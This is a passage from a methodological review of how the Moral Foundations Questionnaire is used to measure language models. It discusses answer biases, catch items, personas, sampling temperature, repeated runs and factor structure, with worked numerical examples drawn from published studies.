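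Studies suggest that newer models differ in whether they tend to agree or disagree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", including models that reason before answering. A researcher therefore cannot correct every model's MFQ scores by the same amount.

The same paper points to a correction that Zhao and colleagues developed in 2021 for classification tasks. They gave a model an input with no content, recorded the probability of each answer, and then divided each answer's probability on real inputs by its recorded value. The table applies the method to an invented MFQ item on a scale from 1 to 6.

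| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without an item | .05 | .05 | .10 | .20 | .40 | .20 | 4.45 |
| Probability with the item | .02 | .03 | .05 | .20 | .40 | .30 | 4.83 |
| After division and rescaling | .08 | .12 | .10 | .20 | .20 | .30 | 4.22 |

After the correction, the digit 5 is no longer the most probable answer, because the model favours it even when there is nothing to rate. But an MFQ prompt without an item still contains the instruction and the answer labels. A model might choose a high rating because the instruction mentions right and wrong, and the correction would then remove part of a meaningful answer.

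### Middle and flat answers

On the MFQ-2, a model can choose the middle option every time and score 3 on all six foundations. The MFQ-30 has no middle option, but a model can still get middle scores. With first-token scoring, a model that gives all six digits the same probability has a mean rating of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Each of its foundation scores is then 21, the same as if it had answered 3 on half of each foundation's items and 4 on the other half.

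When a model gives the same answer to every item, this is easy to miss if human averages lie near the middle of the scale. If a model answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 6, its score on each six-item foundation is 6 × 4 = 24. The table compares this score with the Norwegian sample.

| Foundation | Norwegian mean | Standard deviation | Flat score | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
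| Care | 26.7 | 4.2 | 24 | −0.64 |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 3.8 | 24 | −0.79 |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 4.6 | 24 | +0.52 |
| Authority | 22.0 | 4.5 | 24 | +0.44 |
| Purity | 20.0 | 5.0 | 24 | +0.80 |

The model scores within one standard deviation of the Norwegian mean on all five foundations, even though it didn't use the content of any item. A study that reported only these differences could conclude that the model's moral views are similar to those of Norwegians.

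The problem is visible in the individual ratings, which have a standard deviation of zero. Psychologists screen human surveys for low variation, long runs of identical answers, and contradictory answers to opposite statements. The first two checks work on the MFQ-30, but the third needs reversed items, which the MFQ-30 lacks.

Milder flattening is common when models stand in for survey respondents. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer 68 items about work as those people. The standard deviation of the ratings within one completed questionnaire averaged 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the people. Neither an instruction against response bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap between the simulated and human data. A model can therefore give varied, plausible answers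 and still use too little of the scale. The models were playing assigned people and the items did not concern morality, so the figures do not measure how flat a model's own MFQ answers are.

### Catch items as a test of models

Andersen and Dichas found that some models had foundation scores close to the human averages but gave incoherent answers to the catch items, so they interpreted a model's scores only if it answered those items coherently. They tested six open-weight models: Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two from the Norwegian NorMistral family. The polling company Kantar collected the human data in September 2021 from a web panel that slightly overrepresented highly educated people.

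On the scale from 1 to 6, a respondent passes by rating the relevance of maths skill at 3 or lower and the statement that doing good is better than doing bad at 4 or higher. No constant answer can satisfy both conditions. For a model, Andersen and Dichas calculated the probability of passing from the digit probabilities. Each item had its own conversation, so this is

P(pass) = P(maths rating ≤ 3) × P(good-over-bad rating ≥ 4).

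A model that chose digits at random would pass with a probability of .5 × .5 = .25.

The Norwegian sample of 1,282 already excluded 35 inattentive respondents. Of those who remained, 92.2 per cent passed the new rule, and Andersen and Dichas required a model to pass with at least the same probability. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because one is a share of people and the other describes repeated draws from a single model. Any threshold between 37.2 and 93.8 per cent would have given the same results when items were presented separately, because no model's pass probability fell in that range. A stricter rule that accepted only the extreme answers 1 and 6 would have failed two thirds of the people.

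Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed on the original scale, while Qwen2.5-1.5B and both NorMistral models failed. Qwen2.5-1.5B typically answered 5 regardless of the item. Answering 5 to every item would give it 30 on every foundation, eight to ten points above the Norwegian means for loyalty, authority and purity. Yet Andersen and Dichas found that the scores of all three failing models clustered near the human means. First-token scoring probably explains the difference, because the weighted mean can be much lower than the most likely digit.

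When Andersen and Dichas reversed the scale by swapping the meanings of the digits, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B still passed, but Qwen3-8B's pass probability fell from 99 to about 30 per cent. They take this as a sign that Qwen3-8B responds to a digit's position on the scale rather than to its label. That can be only part of the explanation, because a model that ignored the new labels completely and kept its original digit probabilities would have failed both items almost every time. Qwen3-8B seems to have followed the new labels some of the time.

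Passing the catch items is weak evidence that a model's moral ratings depend on what the items say. A model that rated maths as irrelevant to morality and gave every moral-sounding statement a 6 would always pass, with the maximum score on all five foundations. The catch items can detect a model that gives every item the same rating, but they miss acquiescence that is limited to moral statements. The test also has only one catch item in each half, and a model may have seen both in its training data. Researchers could write a dozen new irrelevant considerations, such as whether someone wore a blue shirt, and a reversed version of each agreement statement.

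The results also come from small models, so they cannot show how often the much larger models behind popular chatbots would fail.

### Distance from the average Norwegian

To express how human a profile looked in a single number, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x contains the model's five foundation scores, μ the Norwegian means, and Σ the variances and covariances of the Norwegian scores. Besides how widely people vary on each foundation, the measure considers which scores tend to rise and fall together.

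For care and fairness alone, with both differences expressed in standard deviations as z₁ and z₂ and a correlation of r = .61, the formula becomes

d² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2r z₁z₂) / (1 − r²).

A model that scores one standard deviation above the mean on both care and fairness has a squared Mahalanobis distance (d²) of 1.2. If it instead scores one standard deviation below the mean on fairness, d² rises to 5.1, because few people combine high care with low fairness.

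The table shows the distances for the three models that passed on the original scale. "Average" means the distance after averaging the foundation scores from both directions of the scale. The persona described a Norwegian survey respondent.

| Model | Original scale | Swapped digits | Average | Average with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.65 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 | 2.37 |
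| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | Failed catch items | Not calculated | 1.81 |

The drop after the digits were swapped cannot reflect the models' morals, since the items and the human sample were the same.

A model can also get a small distance without answering meaningfully. Calculated from the published Norwegian means, standard deviations and correlations, d² would be about 2.0 for a model that chose "slightly agree" or "somewhat relevant" for every item, in both directions of the scale. That is smaller than Gemma 4's d² of 3.65. A model that wrote the same digit throughout would average 21 on every foundation across the two directions and have a d² of about 3.8, almost the same as Gemma 4's and well below Qwen3-14B's 6.26.

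With five foundations, the Norwegian respondents themselves have an average d² of about 5, because people differ from the mean in various ways. A d² near zero describes the population average rather than a typical person, and few people may resemble that average.

The individual foundation scores are more informative than the distance, because a model that gave every item the same answer would show no gap between individualizing and binding scores. Gemma 4's scores, averaged over both directions, were 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, about six points above the Norwegians, and its binding scores were close to theirs. Like the human respondents, it scored higher on the individualizing foundations than on the binding ones, but its gap was roughly twice as large. Qwen3-14B broke this pattern by scoring 26.7 on purity, compared with a Norwegian mean of 20.0.

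Andersen and Dichas ran each condition once. They calculated the scores from the stored digit probabilities, so repeating the same prompt would have added little. But they did not test other wordings of the instruction, and the distances have no margin of error for differences in wording.

### What a persona changes

The persona in the table was an adult Norwegian from a representative web panel, probably with slightly more education than average, who had grown up in a Nordic welfare society. Giving the models this persona reduced d² by 44 per cent for Gemma 4 and 62 per cent for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-8B, the comparison is possible only on the original scale, where d² fell by 77 per cent, from 11.59 to 2.69. With the digits swapped, the persona also raised this model's probability of passing the catch items from about 30 to about 98 per cent.

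Andersen and Dichas emphasize that the persona contained no human scores or example answers. They see the change in Qwen3-8B as an example of what Peereboom and colleagues called "cognitive phantoms", traits that a model appears to have when given a questionnaire but may not actually have. On their reading, the questionnaire may measure nothing stable in some models until they are prompted to play a respondent.

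The persona's wording could explain both effects more simply. It said the respondent answered "honestly and attentively", which could have been enough to make Qwen3-8B follow the swapped labels. It also gave the respondent a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. A model can act on the word "moderate" by choosing ratings nearer the middle, which alone would bring its scores closer to the Norwegian means. The distances with the persona, from 1.81 to 2.37, are about the same as the 2.0 for a respondent who slightly agrees with everything. The models' high pass rates rule out completely flat answers, but not ratings pulled toward the middle. Andersen and Dichas could separate the explanations by adding only the request for attention, only the moderate outlook, or only the Norwegian background. They also used the same human sample to design and evaluate the persona, so the improvement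 might be smaller on a new sample.

Personas with opposite moral outlooks provide a better test of whether a model responds to the content of the items. Andersen and Dichas wrote an individualizing persona, who cares most about protecting vulnerable individuals and treating them fairly, and a binding persona, who cares most about loyalty, tradition and respect for institutions. They measured how much higher the average binding score was under the binding persona than under the individualizing one, and how much higher the average individualizing score was under the individualizing persona than under the binding one. They then added the two differences, for a maximum of 60 points.

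| Model | Total shift between personas |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 |
| NorMistral-11B | About 11.5 |
| NorMistral-7B | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4 |

The two models with almost no shift had also failed the catch items, which is further evidence that their ratings hardly depend on content. A general agreement bias cannot produce a large shift on its own, because it would raise binding and individualizing scores together under either persona. A large shift shows that a model can distinguish the two groups of foundations when told which one to favour, but not which group it favours without a persona.

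NorMistral-11B does not fit cleanly among either the models that respond to content or those that don't. It shifted by about 11.5 points, so its ratings depended on the persona and the group of items, but it failed the catch items. With the Norwegian persona, its average pass probability was 19.3 per cent, compared with 17.1 for NorMistral-7B and 33.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Andersen and Dichas also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. They subtracted the model's activations for one sentence from those for a contrasting sentence, then added a multiple of the difference while the model answered the questionnaire. When they steered Gemma 4 from loyalty towards betrayal, its loyalty score rose from 24.2 to 25.2 instead of falling. The gap between its highest and lowest foundation scores shrank from 12.6 points to 4.7, flattening its profile.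 Yet d² fell from 5.42 to 1.87, so the failed intervention made the model look more Norwegian.

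## Sampling temperature and repeated administration

Because of random sampling, a language model can rate the same MFQ item differently when given an identical prompt. Researchers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, or average it out by repeating the questionnaire. But lowering the temperature can change the score, and repetition doesn't remove errors that come from the prompt.

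### How temperature changes the score

A model first assigns every possible token a raw number, called a logit, which the program then converts into a probability. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, calculate the probability of the answer digit n at temperature T as

pₙ(T) = exp(zₙ / T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ / T),

where zₙ is the logit of digit n and the sum runs over the digits 0 to 5. Raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same answer. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, 1/T is 2, so each probability is multiplied by itself. A rating with a probability of .35 gets .35² = .1225, and rescaling turns this into .51 if the six squares add up to .24.

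The table applies the formula to the example item from the comparison of majority votes and averages. The last column shows the foundation score if all six items had these probabilities.

| Temperature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Foundation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .10 | .10 | .14 | .19 | .26 | .22 | 3.07 | 1.59 | 18.4 |
| 1 | .05 | .05 | .10 | .20 | .35 | .25 | 3.50 | 1.36 | 21.0 |
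| 0.5 | .01 | .01 | .04 | .17 | .51 | .26 | 3.94 | 0.92 | 23.6 |
| 0.1 | .00 | .00 | .00 | .00 | .96 | .03 | 4.03 | 0.19 | 24.2 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 24.0 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raises the foundation score by three points with the same model and prompt. The score moves towards the most likely rating, which can be above or below the mean. Very high temperatures make all six ratings, 0 to 5, almost equally likely and move the mean towards 2.5.

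Temperature can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model answers 3 with a probability of .45, 4 with .40 and 5 with .15. At temperature 1, its mean rating is 3.7 and its foundation score is 22.2, compared with 21 for the first model. Near 0, it always answers 3 and scores 18, while the first model scores 24. If the items measured loyalty, the second model would be slightly more loyal than the first at temperature 1 and much less loyal near 0.

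At a temperature near 0, the first model answers 4 every time, even though at temperature 1 it would choose another rating about two thirds of the time. A model that gave the 4 a probability of .99 would be just as repeatable, so perfect repeatability at this setting doesn't show that a model has a firm position. Researchers who want to describe the answers a product's users get should use that product's temperature. Some providers don't let users change the temperature of their reasoning models, so researchers studying those models can only repeat the question and report the spread of answers.

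### What a retest compares

Researchers can retest a model by drawing another answer from the same prompt, changing the random seed or provider, or testing a later version of the model under the same name.

Sampling another answer from the model measures only the randomness of the sampling. This has no human equivalent, because a person cannot answer an item, forget having done so and answer it again in the same state of mind.

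The random seed is the number that starts the program's sequence of random draws. A new seed gives another draw, while reusing the old seed on the same software can reproduce the old answers. Changing the provider is a stricter test because two companies that host the same open model may add different standing instructions or store the model's weights with different precision, which can change the probabilities themselves. For example, Abdulhai and colleagues used a quantized version of PaLM, with its weights stored less precisely to save memory. The closest human equivalent of changing the provider is retaking the test in a different room with a different examiner.

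A later version of a model is a different model, even if it keeps the same name. Costa and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and its successor, V3.1. The foundation scores shown here are from the tests without a persona and use the 30-point scale.

| Foundation | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 27.4 | 27.0 | −0.4 |
| Fairness | 28.3 | 28.9 | +0.6 |
| Loyalty | 17.7 | 17.5 | −0.2 |
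| Authority | 19.2 | 14.9 | −4.3 |
| Purity | 15.3 | 8.1 | −7.2 |

If a service replaced V3 with V3.1 without changing the name, a researcher who repeated the test would see the purity score fall by seven points. More runs on either version alone would not have predicted this drop. Researchers therefore need to record the exact version and the date of testing. Repeating the test a month later is informative only if the model or the service may have changed, because time alone does not alter a model with fixed weights.

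### How stable people's scores are

People have new experiences between tests, and their moods and attention vary. Graham and colleagues retested 123 students after an average of 37.4 days, and Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa retested 137 people after about a month. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) lists the two sets of results together.

| Foundation | Retest correlation, Graham and colleagues | Retest correlation, Curry and colleagues |
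|---|---|---|
| Care | .71 | .51 |
| Fairness | .68 | .46 |
| Loyalty | .69 | .62 |
| Authority | .71 | .59 |
| Purity | .82 | .75 |

The two studies used similar intervals, so the lower correlations in the second one show that reliability also depends on the sample. Participants in the second study were 53 years old on average, while the students in the first were about 20.

People often change individual ratings when they retake the MFQ. Rehren analysed data from a panel study by Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, in which 127 people answered the questionnaire three times. Over the one-year interval, people changed between 34 and 45 per cent of their ratings of the moral statements, depending on the foundation. Between 10 and 15 per cent of the ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, from agreement to disagreement or the reverse. Rehren found that reconsidering views in the light of reasons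 could not easily explain changes in moral judgment, so some of the variation in human answers may be as arbitrary as a random draw.

A retest correlation measures whether respondents keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone's loyalty score rose by three points, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation also requires several respondents whose scores differ, so a single model has no retest correlation, even if it returns the same score twice. A researcher could test many models twice and correlate the two sets of scores. This would show how reliable the test is for that group, but not how stable any one model's scores are.

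The human correlation can be converted into points for a rough comparison. With a correlation of .69 and the Norwegian standard deviation of 4.6 for loyalty, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of

4.6 × √(2 × (1 − .69)) ≈ 3.6 points.

For a model answering six items like the one in the temperature table, the corresponding figure for two runs is 4.7 points at temperature 1 and 0.7 points at temperature 0.1. The same model can therefore look less stable or far more stable than a person, depending on temperature, a setting that people don't have.

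### Fifty or a hundred runs

MFQ studies differ in how often they repeat the questionnaire and in what changes between repetitions. Abdulhai and colleagues gave GPT-3 each item 50 times at temperature 0, so random sampling can explain little of the variation in its answers. Only the rating attached to the prompt's example, "The sky is blue", changed between repetitions. With six possible ratings, the 50 repetitions amounted to about six different prompts.

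This meaningless example changed the answers considerably. For one GPT-3 version, davinci-002, the standard deviations of the answers to the first ten items ranged from 0.45 to 1.17. For davinci-003, the answers to five of these items did not vary, while three items had standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5. The majority vote hides this sensitivity. The same problem can arise in any study that reports the number of repetitions but not what varied between them.

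Abdulhai and colleagues deliberately varied the context in a test with 50 unrelated book dialogues. They argued that if the scores depended heavily on the dialogue, a consistent moral bias would be unlikely to affect the model's other tasks. GPT-3's fairness and loyalty scores varied little, its care and authority scores varied more, and PaLM was more consistent than GPT-3. This test gives better evidence of stability than repeating one prompt 50 times at temperature 0, which would have produced nearly identical answers. But the questionnaire's instructions and answer scale stayed the same, so the test could not detect errors they caused.

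Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 100 times to each of four models in each of eight languages, enough runs to make the averages precise. GPT-4o-mini's average care score was 4.90 in English and 4.18 in Spanish, with standard deviations between runs of 0.12 and 0.18. Dividing these by the square root of 100 gives standard errors of only 0.012 and 0.018. Llama 3.1 scored exactly 5.00 on care in all 100 French runs and 4.00 in all 100 Russian runs.

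Random variation in sampling cannot explain such differences, but they do not necessarily reflect the moral norms of French or Russian speakers either. Each language had one translated set of instructions, and a different translation might have produced a different score. The instructions also prohibited negative sentences about the subject of the prompt. The lowest answer option, "Does not describe me at all", is a negative sentence, so this rule may have made the models less likely to choose it, which could have raised the scores in every run.

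The 100 runs also can't be treated as 100 respondents. Aksoy compared the runs with answers from 100 randomly selected people per language, using a statistical test that weighs the difference between averages against the variation within each group. The human answers vary because people hold different moral views, whereas the model's vary because each run is a new draw from the same set of probabilities. More runs make even a tiny difference statistically significant, although they add no new respondents.

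*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) reports the opposite problem, too little variation. Münker collected 50 samples of the MFQ-2 for each combination of model and cultural persona, at the models' default temperatures, and treated them as synthetic populations. On several items, Llama 3.3 70B's answers varied so little that he could not calculate the test statistic, and 50 copies of one answer give no more information about the variety of opinion in a country than one copy does.

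### Repetition within and across personas

Costa and colleagues separated variation between runs from variation between prompts. They gave each of 15 models 100 persona descriptions and asked each of the 30 scored MFQ items ten times per persona, at a temperature of 0.1. This required 30,000 single-item requests per model.

Let σₚq be the standard deviation of the ten ratings that a model gives to question q while playing persona p. Averaging this value over all personas and questions gives σ̄, and a model's moral robustness is

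R = 1 / σ̄.

To measure moral susceptibility, Costa and colleagues first averaged the ten ratings for each persona and question. For each question, they then calculated the standard deviation of these averages across personas, τq. Susceptibility, S, is the mean of τq over the 30 questions. A model has high robustness if it gives the same ratings each time it plays a given persona, and high susceptibility if its ratings change a lot from one persona to another.

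| Model | Robustness (R) | Average standard deviation between runs (1/R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.011 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.103 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.218 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.302 | 0.77 |
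| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as robust as DeepSeek V3, but the ratio exaggerates the practical difference. If DeepSeek V3's ratings of six items vary independently by 0.306 points each, their sum varies by 0.306 × √6 ≈ 0.7 points on the 30-point scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sum varies by 0.02 points. Neither amount would matter much in a comparison of foundation scores. The robustness score R also grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0, because it divides by the variation, so it is meaningful only for a stated temperature.

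Susceptibility differed much less between models, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had almost no correlation with robustness (−.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings hardly varied between runs with the same persona, but its average rating of a question varied by 0.75 points between personas, about 80 times as much. Repeating the questionnaire with only one persona would not show how much the model's scores depend on the persona.

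Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model how to respond, because the company that made a model accounted for 96 per cent of the differences in robustness on a logarithmic scale. But models from one company also tend to share the software that runs them. Training alone also does not easily explain the lowest scores in the table. At a temperature of 0.1, the answers of a model that alternates between two neighbouring digits have a standard deviation of 0.3 only if the digits' probabilities at temperature 1 were about .55 and .45. Unless a large share of DeepSeek V3's answers were such near ties, something else must have varied between runs, perhaps the provider's handling of the temperature. The researchers published a comparison of sampled answers with the temperature formula only for OpenAI models, where the two agreed well.

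They attribute susceptibility to pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, partly because susceptibility showed no clear pattern by company. This evidence is weaker because company still accounted for 54 per cent of the differences in susceptibility, and the result may have missed statistical significance (p = .137) only because the sample was small, with 15 models from six companies.

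The study also asked each item ten times without a persona. The standard errors published with these profiles probably describe how much the items of a foundation differ from one another, although they supposedly come from the repeated runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fairness rating is 3.00 with a standard error of 1.00, but the largest possible standard error for ten runs on a scale from 0 to 5 is 0.83, which would require five runs averaging 0 and five averaging 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's care score of 4.50 ± 0.22 is exactly what three items rated 4 and three rated 5 would produce, even if the model repeated those ratings in every run.

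### Reasoning before the answer

Models that reason before they answer have another source of variation. Let c stand for a chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, and r for the final rating. The probability of a rating is then

P(r) = Σ P(c) × P(r | c),

where the sum runs over all the chains of reasoning the model could produce. The answer digit may be almost certain once the reasoning is complete, while the reasoning itself differs from run to run.

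Suppose a model answers the item about pride in one's country's history many times. In 70 per cent of runs, its reasoning stresses shared identity and leads to a 4, and in the other 30 per cent it stresses past injustices and leads to a 2. Across runs, the mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.92. Within each run, however, the probability of the chosen digit is close to 1, so first-token scoring after a single chain of reasoning would give either 4 or 2 and miss the variation between runs.

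A low temperature also makes the reasoning more repeatable, because the setting applies to every token. But in a long chain of reasoning, small differences can arise at many points and lead to another conclusion. This could contribute to the low robustness of Grok 4, which reasons before answering, but it cannot explain the similar result for DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason first. Costa and colleagues asked for the numerical rating before the explanation, so the visible explanation could not affect the rating.

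For reasoning models, the researcher therefore has to repeat the whole answer, including the reasoning. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), which used short moral scenarios instead of the MFQ, averaged ten queries per question for most models. Kirgis used probability-weighted ratings only for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, because he could not get suitable probabilities for the others. With the standard deviation of 0.92 from the example, an average of ten queries still has a standard error of 0.29. Kirgis also kept each provider's default temperature. This is realistic, but if the defaults differ, some of the differences between companies may come from the temperature.

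### More runs or more prompts

Suppose a foundation score varies between equally reasonable prompts with a variance of σ²ₚ, and between runs of the same prompt with a variance of σ²ᵣ. If a researcher uses K randomly chosen prompts and runs each one R times (R now being a number of runs), the variance of the overall average is

σ²ₚ / K + σ²ᵣ / (K × R).

Running each prompt more times shrinks only the second term. With one prompt, the first term stays at σ²ₚ however often the researcher repeats the test. The table assumes a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts and 3.3 points between runs. The 3.3 is calculated from the example item, for a six-item foundation at temperature 1.

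| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.4 |

A hundred runs spread over ten prompts give a much more accurate average than a thousand runs of one prompt. A researcher who uses only one prompt may not notice how inaccurate the average is, because the error calculated from the runs alone is 3.3 / √1,000 ≈ 0.1 points, about a twentieth of the actual error.

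Using 100 prompts once each gives the most accurate average but, as with item orders, cannot separate the effect of the prompts from chance. Using 25 prompts four times each makes that separation possible and is nearly as accurate. The prompts have to differ in ways that could affect the answer, such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and the ending of the prompt. For example, 100 prompts that all kept the original order of the options would have missed the flip that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu reported in GPT-3.5's stated politics.

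## Whether the five foundations appear in the answers of models

The average of six ratings is a purity score only if the six items measure one thing and the loyalty items measure something else. Repeating the questionnaire under many prompts makes the average precise but doesn't show whether this is true. Psychologists check it by looking at which answers rise and fall together across respondents. With language models, it is unclear what counts as a respondent, and even in people the five foundations are less distinct than reporting five separate scores implies.

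### Five foundations in people

Graham and colleagues reported in 2011 that five factors fitted their respondents' answers better than fewer factors did. Later, however, Zakharin and Bates found that five-factor models fitted human answers poorly, and the questionnaire failed every test of invariance in the comparison of Iranians and Americans. Atari and colleagues replaced the questionnaire with the MFQ-2, which did better in 19 nations but still had problems with purity.

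The Norwegian data that Andersen and Dichas used as their human reference show how little room there is for five separate dimensions. Foundation scores contain measurement error, which makes the correlation between two of them look weaker than the correlation between the underlying traits. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

corrected r = r / √(α₁ × α₂).

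For care and fairness this gives .61 / √(.62 × .64) = .97.

| Pair of foundations | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | .61 | .97 |
| Loyalty and authority | .67 | .96 |
| Authority and purity | .65 | .93 |
| Loyalty and purity | .64 | .90 |
| The six pairs that mix the two groups | .08 to .37 | .12 to .56 |

After correction for measurement error, these 1,282 people rank almost the same on care as on fairness, and almost the same on loyalty as on authority. The corrected correlations are probably somewhat too high, because alpha tends to understate reliability when some items reflect the trait more strongly than others. Even so, the sample supports two groups of foundations much more clearly than five separate ones.

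A language model whose answers do not separate care from fairness may therefore be no different from a Norwegian sample, but failing to separate care from authority would make it quite different.

### The factor model

Factor analysis describes each rating as the sum of a baseline, a contribution from the trait, and error. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a linear version of this model to explain what has to hold before anyone compares two groups. With slightly different symbols, the rating of item i is

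xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, νᵢ the item's baseline (or intercept), λᵢ its loading and εᵢ the error. The loading shows how many points the rating rises when the trait rises by one unit.

A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to:

F(x | ξ, group) = F(x | ξ).

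The table shows what happens to a foundation score when this condition fails. It assumes six identical loyalty items scored from 0 to 5 and compares respondents whose loyalty is 2 with those whose loyalty is 4.

| Group | Baseline ν | Loading λ | Score when ξ = 2 | Score when ξ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 25.2 |
| Models with a higher baseline | 1.75 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 29.7 |
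| Models with a weaker loading | 1.8 | 0.4 | 15.6 | 20.4 |
| Models with no loading | 3.0 | 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

If models have a higher baseline, a model scores 4.5 points above an equally loyal person, so scores can be meaningfully compared between models but not between models and people. If the loading is weaker, the gap between two models is half as large as the gap between two people with the same difference in loyalty. If there is no loading, the score is unrelated to loyalty, even though a score of 18 looks plausible.

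Psychologists call equal loadings metric invariance and equal baselines scalar invariance, and a stricter check also requires equal error variances. They can test for any of these only if the factor model fits acceptably within each group. In their study of personality tests, Sühr and colleagues did not formally compare loadings because the factor model did not fit any language model's answers acceptably.

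Invariance may not hold between language models either. In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning a model on legal questions, which could raise its score on a general knowledge test without raising its general intelligence. Similarly, if one company trains its model on statements about respect for tradition, the model's authority score could rise for a reason that doesn't apply to other models.

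### What counts as a sample of models

All of this requires a sample of respondents who differ. Researchers have obtained one in three ways, and the resulting correlations answer different questions.

| Respondents | Why their answers differ | What a shared factor could show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | Random sampling, and earlier answers in a shared conversation | Which answers the model tends to give together |
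| One model playing many personas | The descriptions in the prompts | Which attitudes the model expects to find together in people |
| Many models | Training data, post-training and size | On which dimensions models differ from one another |

In human studies, the factors describe differences between individuals, and only a sample of many models resembles that. Running one model repeatedly is closer to testing one person several hundred times. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) point out in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* that no psychologist would validate a questionnaire that way. They nevertheless treat a model as a population, arguing that it learned from the writing of many people and draws each answer from what it learned.

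Repeated runs cannot show whether the five foundations appear in a model's answers if each item has its own conversation, because the random draws for different items are then independent. Andersen and Dichas tried to simulate respondents by drawing answers from their models' stored digit probabilities, and the covariances between items shrank towards zero. They concluded that their procedure could not test whether the models reproduce the human correlations between foundations.

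They compared the order of the average scores, and they describe the Qwen3 profiles, which have high purity ratings, as ordered moral structures that differ from the human one. But the order of five averages doesn't show whether the foundations are separate factors, because a group of models could all give purity high ratings and still have purity and loyalty scores that rise and fall together.

Personas make a model's answers vary a lot, but the researcher partly decides how they vary. If half the prompts used Andersen and Dichas's individualizing persona and the other half their binding persona, a factor analysis of the combined answers would find an individualizing and a binding dimension, because the researcher wrote them into the prompts. Personas that mention only age, job and hobbies are a fairer test, since the model has to supply the moral attitudes itself.

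### When alpha is 0 and when it is .86

The choice of respondents also determines Cronbach's alpha. Take six care items, and suppose a model answers each one separately, with a variance of 1 between runs. Because the draws are independent, the variance of the total is simply 6 × 1 = 6, so

α = 6/5 × (1 − 6/6) = 0.

A model might give great weight to care and rate every care item close to 5 on average. Cronbach's alpha would still be 0 if the deviations from those averages were independent noise, because alpha measures only whether the deviations correlate across items.

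Now suppose the respondents are different models that all give care the same weight but differ in how readily they agree with statements. This tendency adds the same amount to all six of a model's ratings, and it also has a variance of 1. Each item then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the six item variances add up to 12. In the total, the shared amount counts six times, so it contributes 6² × 1 = 36, and the independent noise contributes 6. The result is

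α = 6/5 × (1 − 12/42) = .86.

This alpha of .86 is higher than that of any foundation in the Norwegian sample, although these models do not differ at all in their concern for care. Six items picked from all five foundations would give the same alpha, and all 30 items together would give .97.

Reversing three of the six items would reveal the problem, because the agreement tendency would cancel out of the total. The variance of the total would fall to 6 and the item variances would still add up to 12, so alpha would be 6/5 × (1 − 12/6) = −1.2. A negative alpha would be easy to notice, but the MFQ-30 has no reversed items to produce one.

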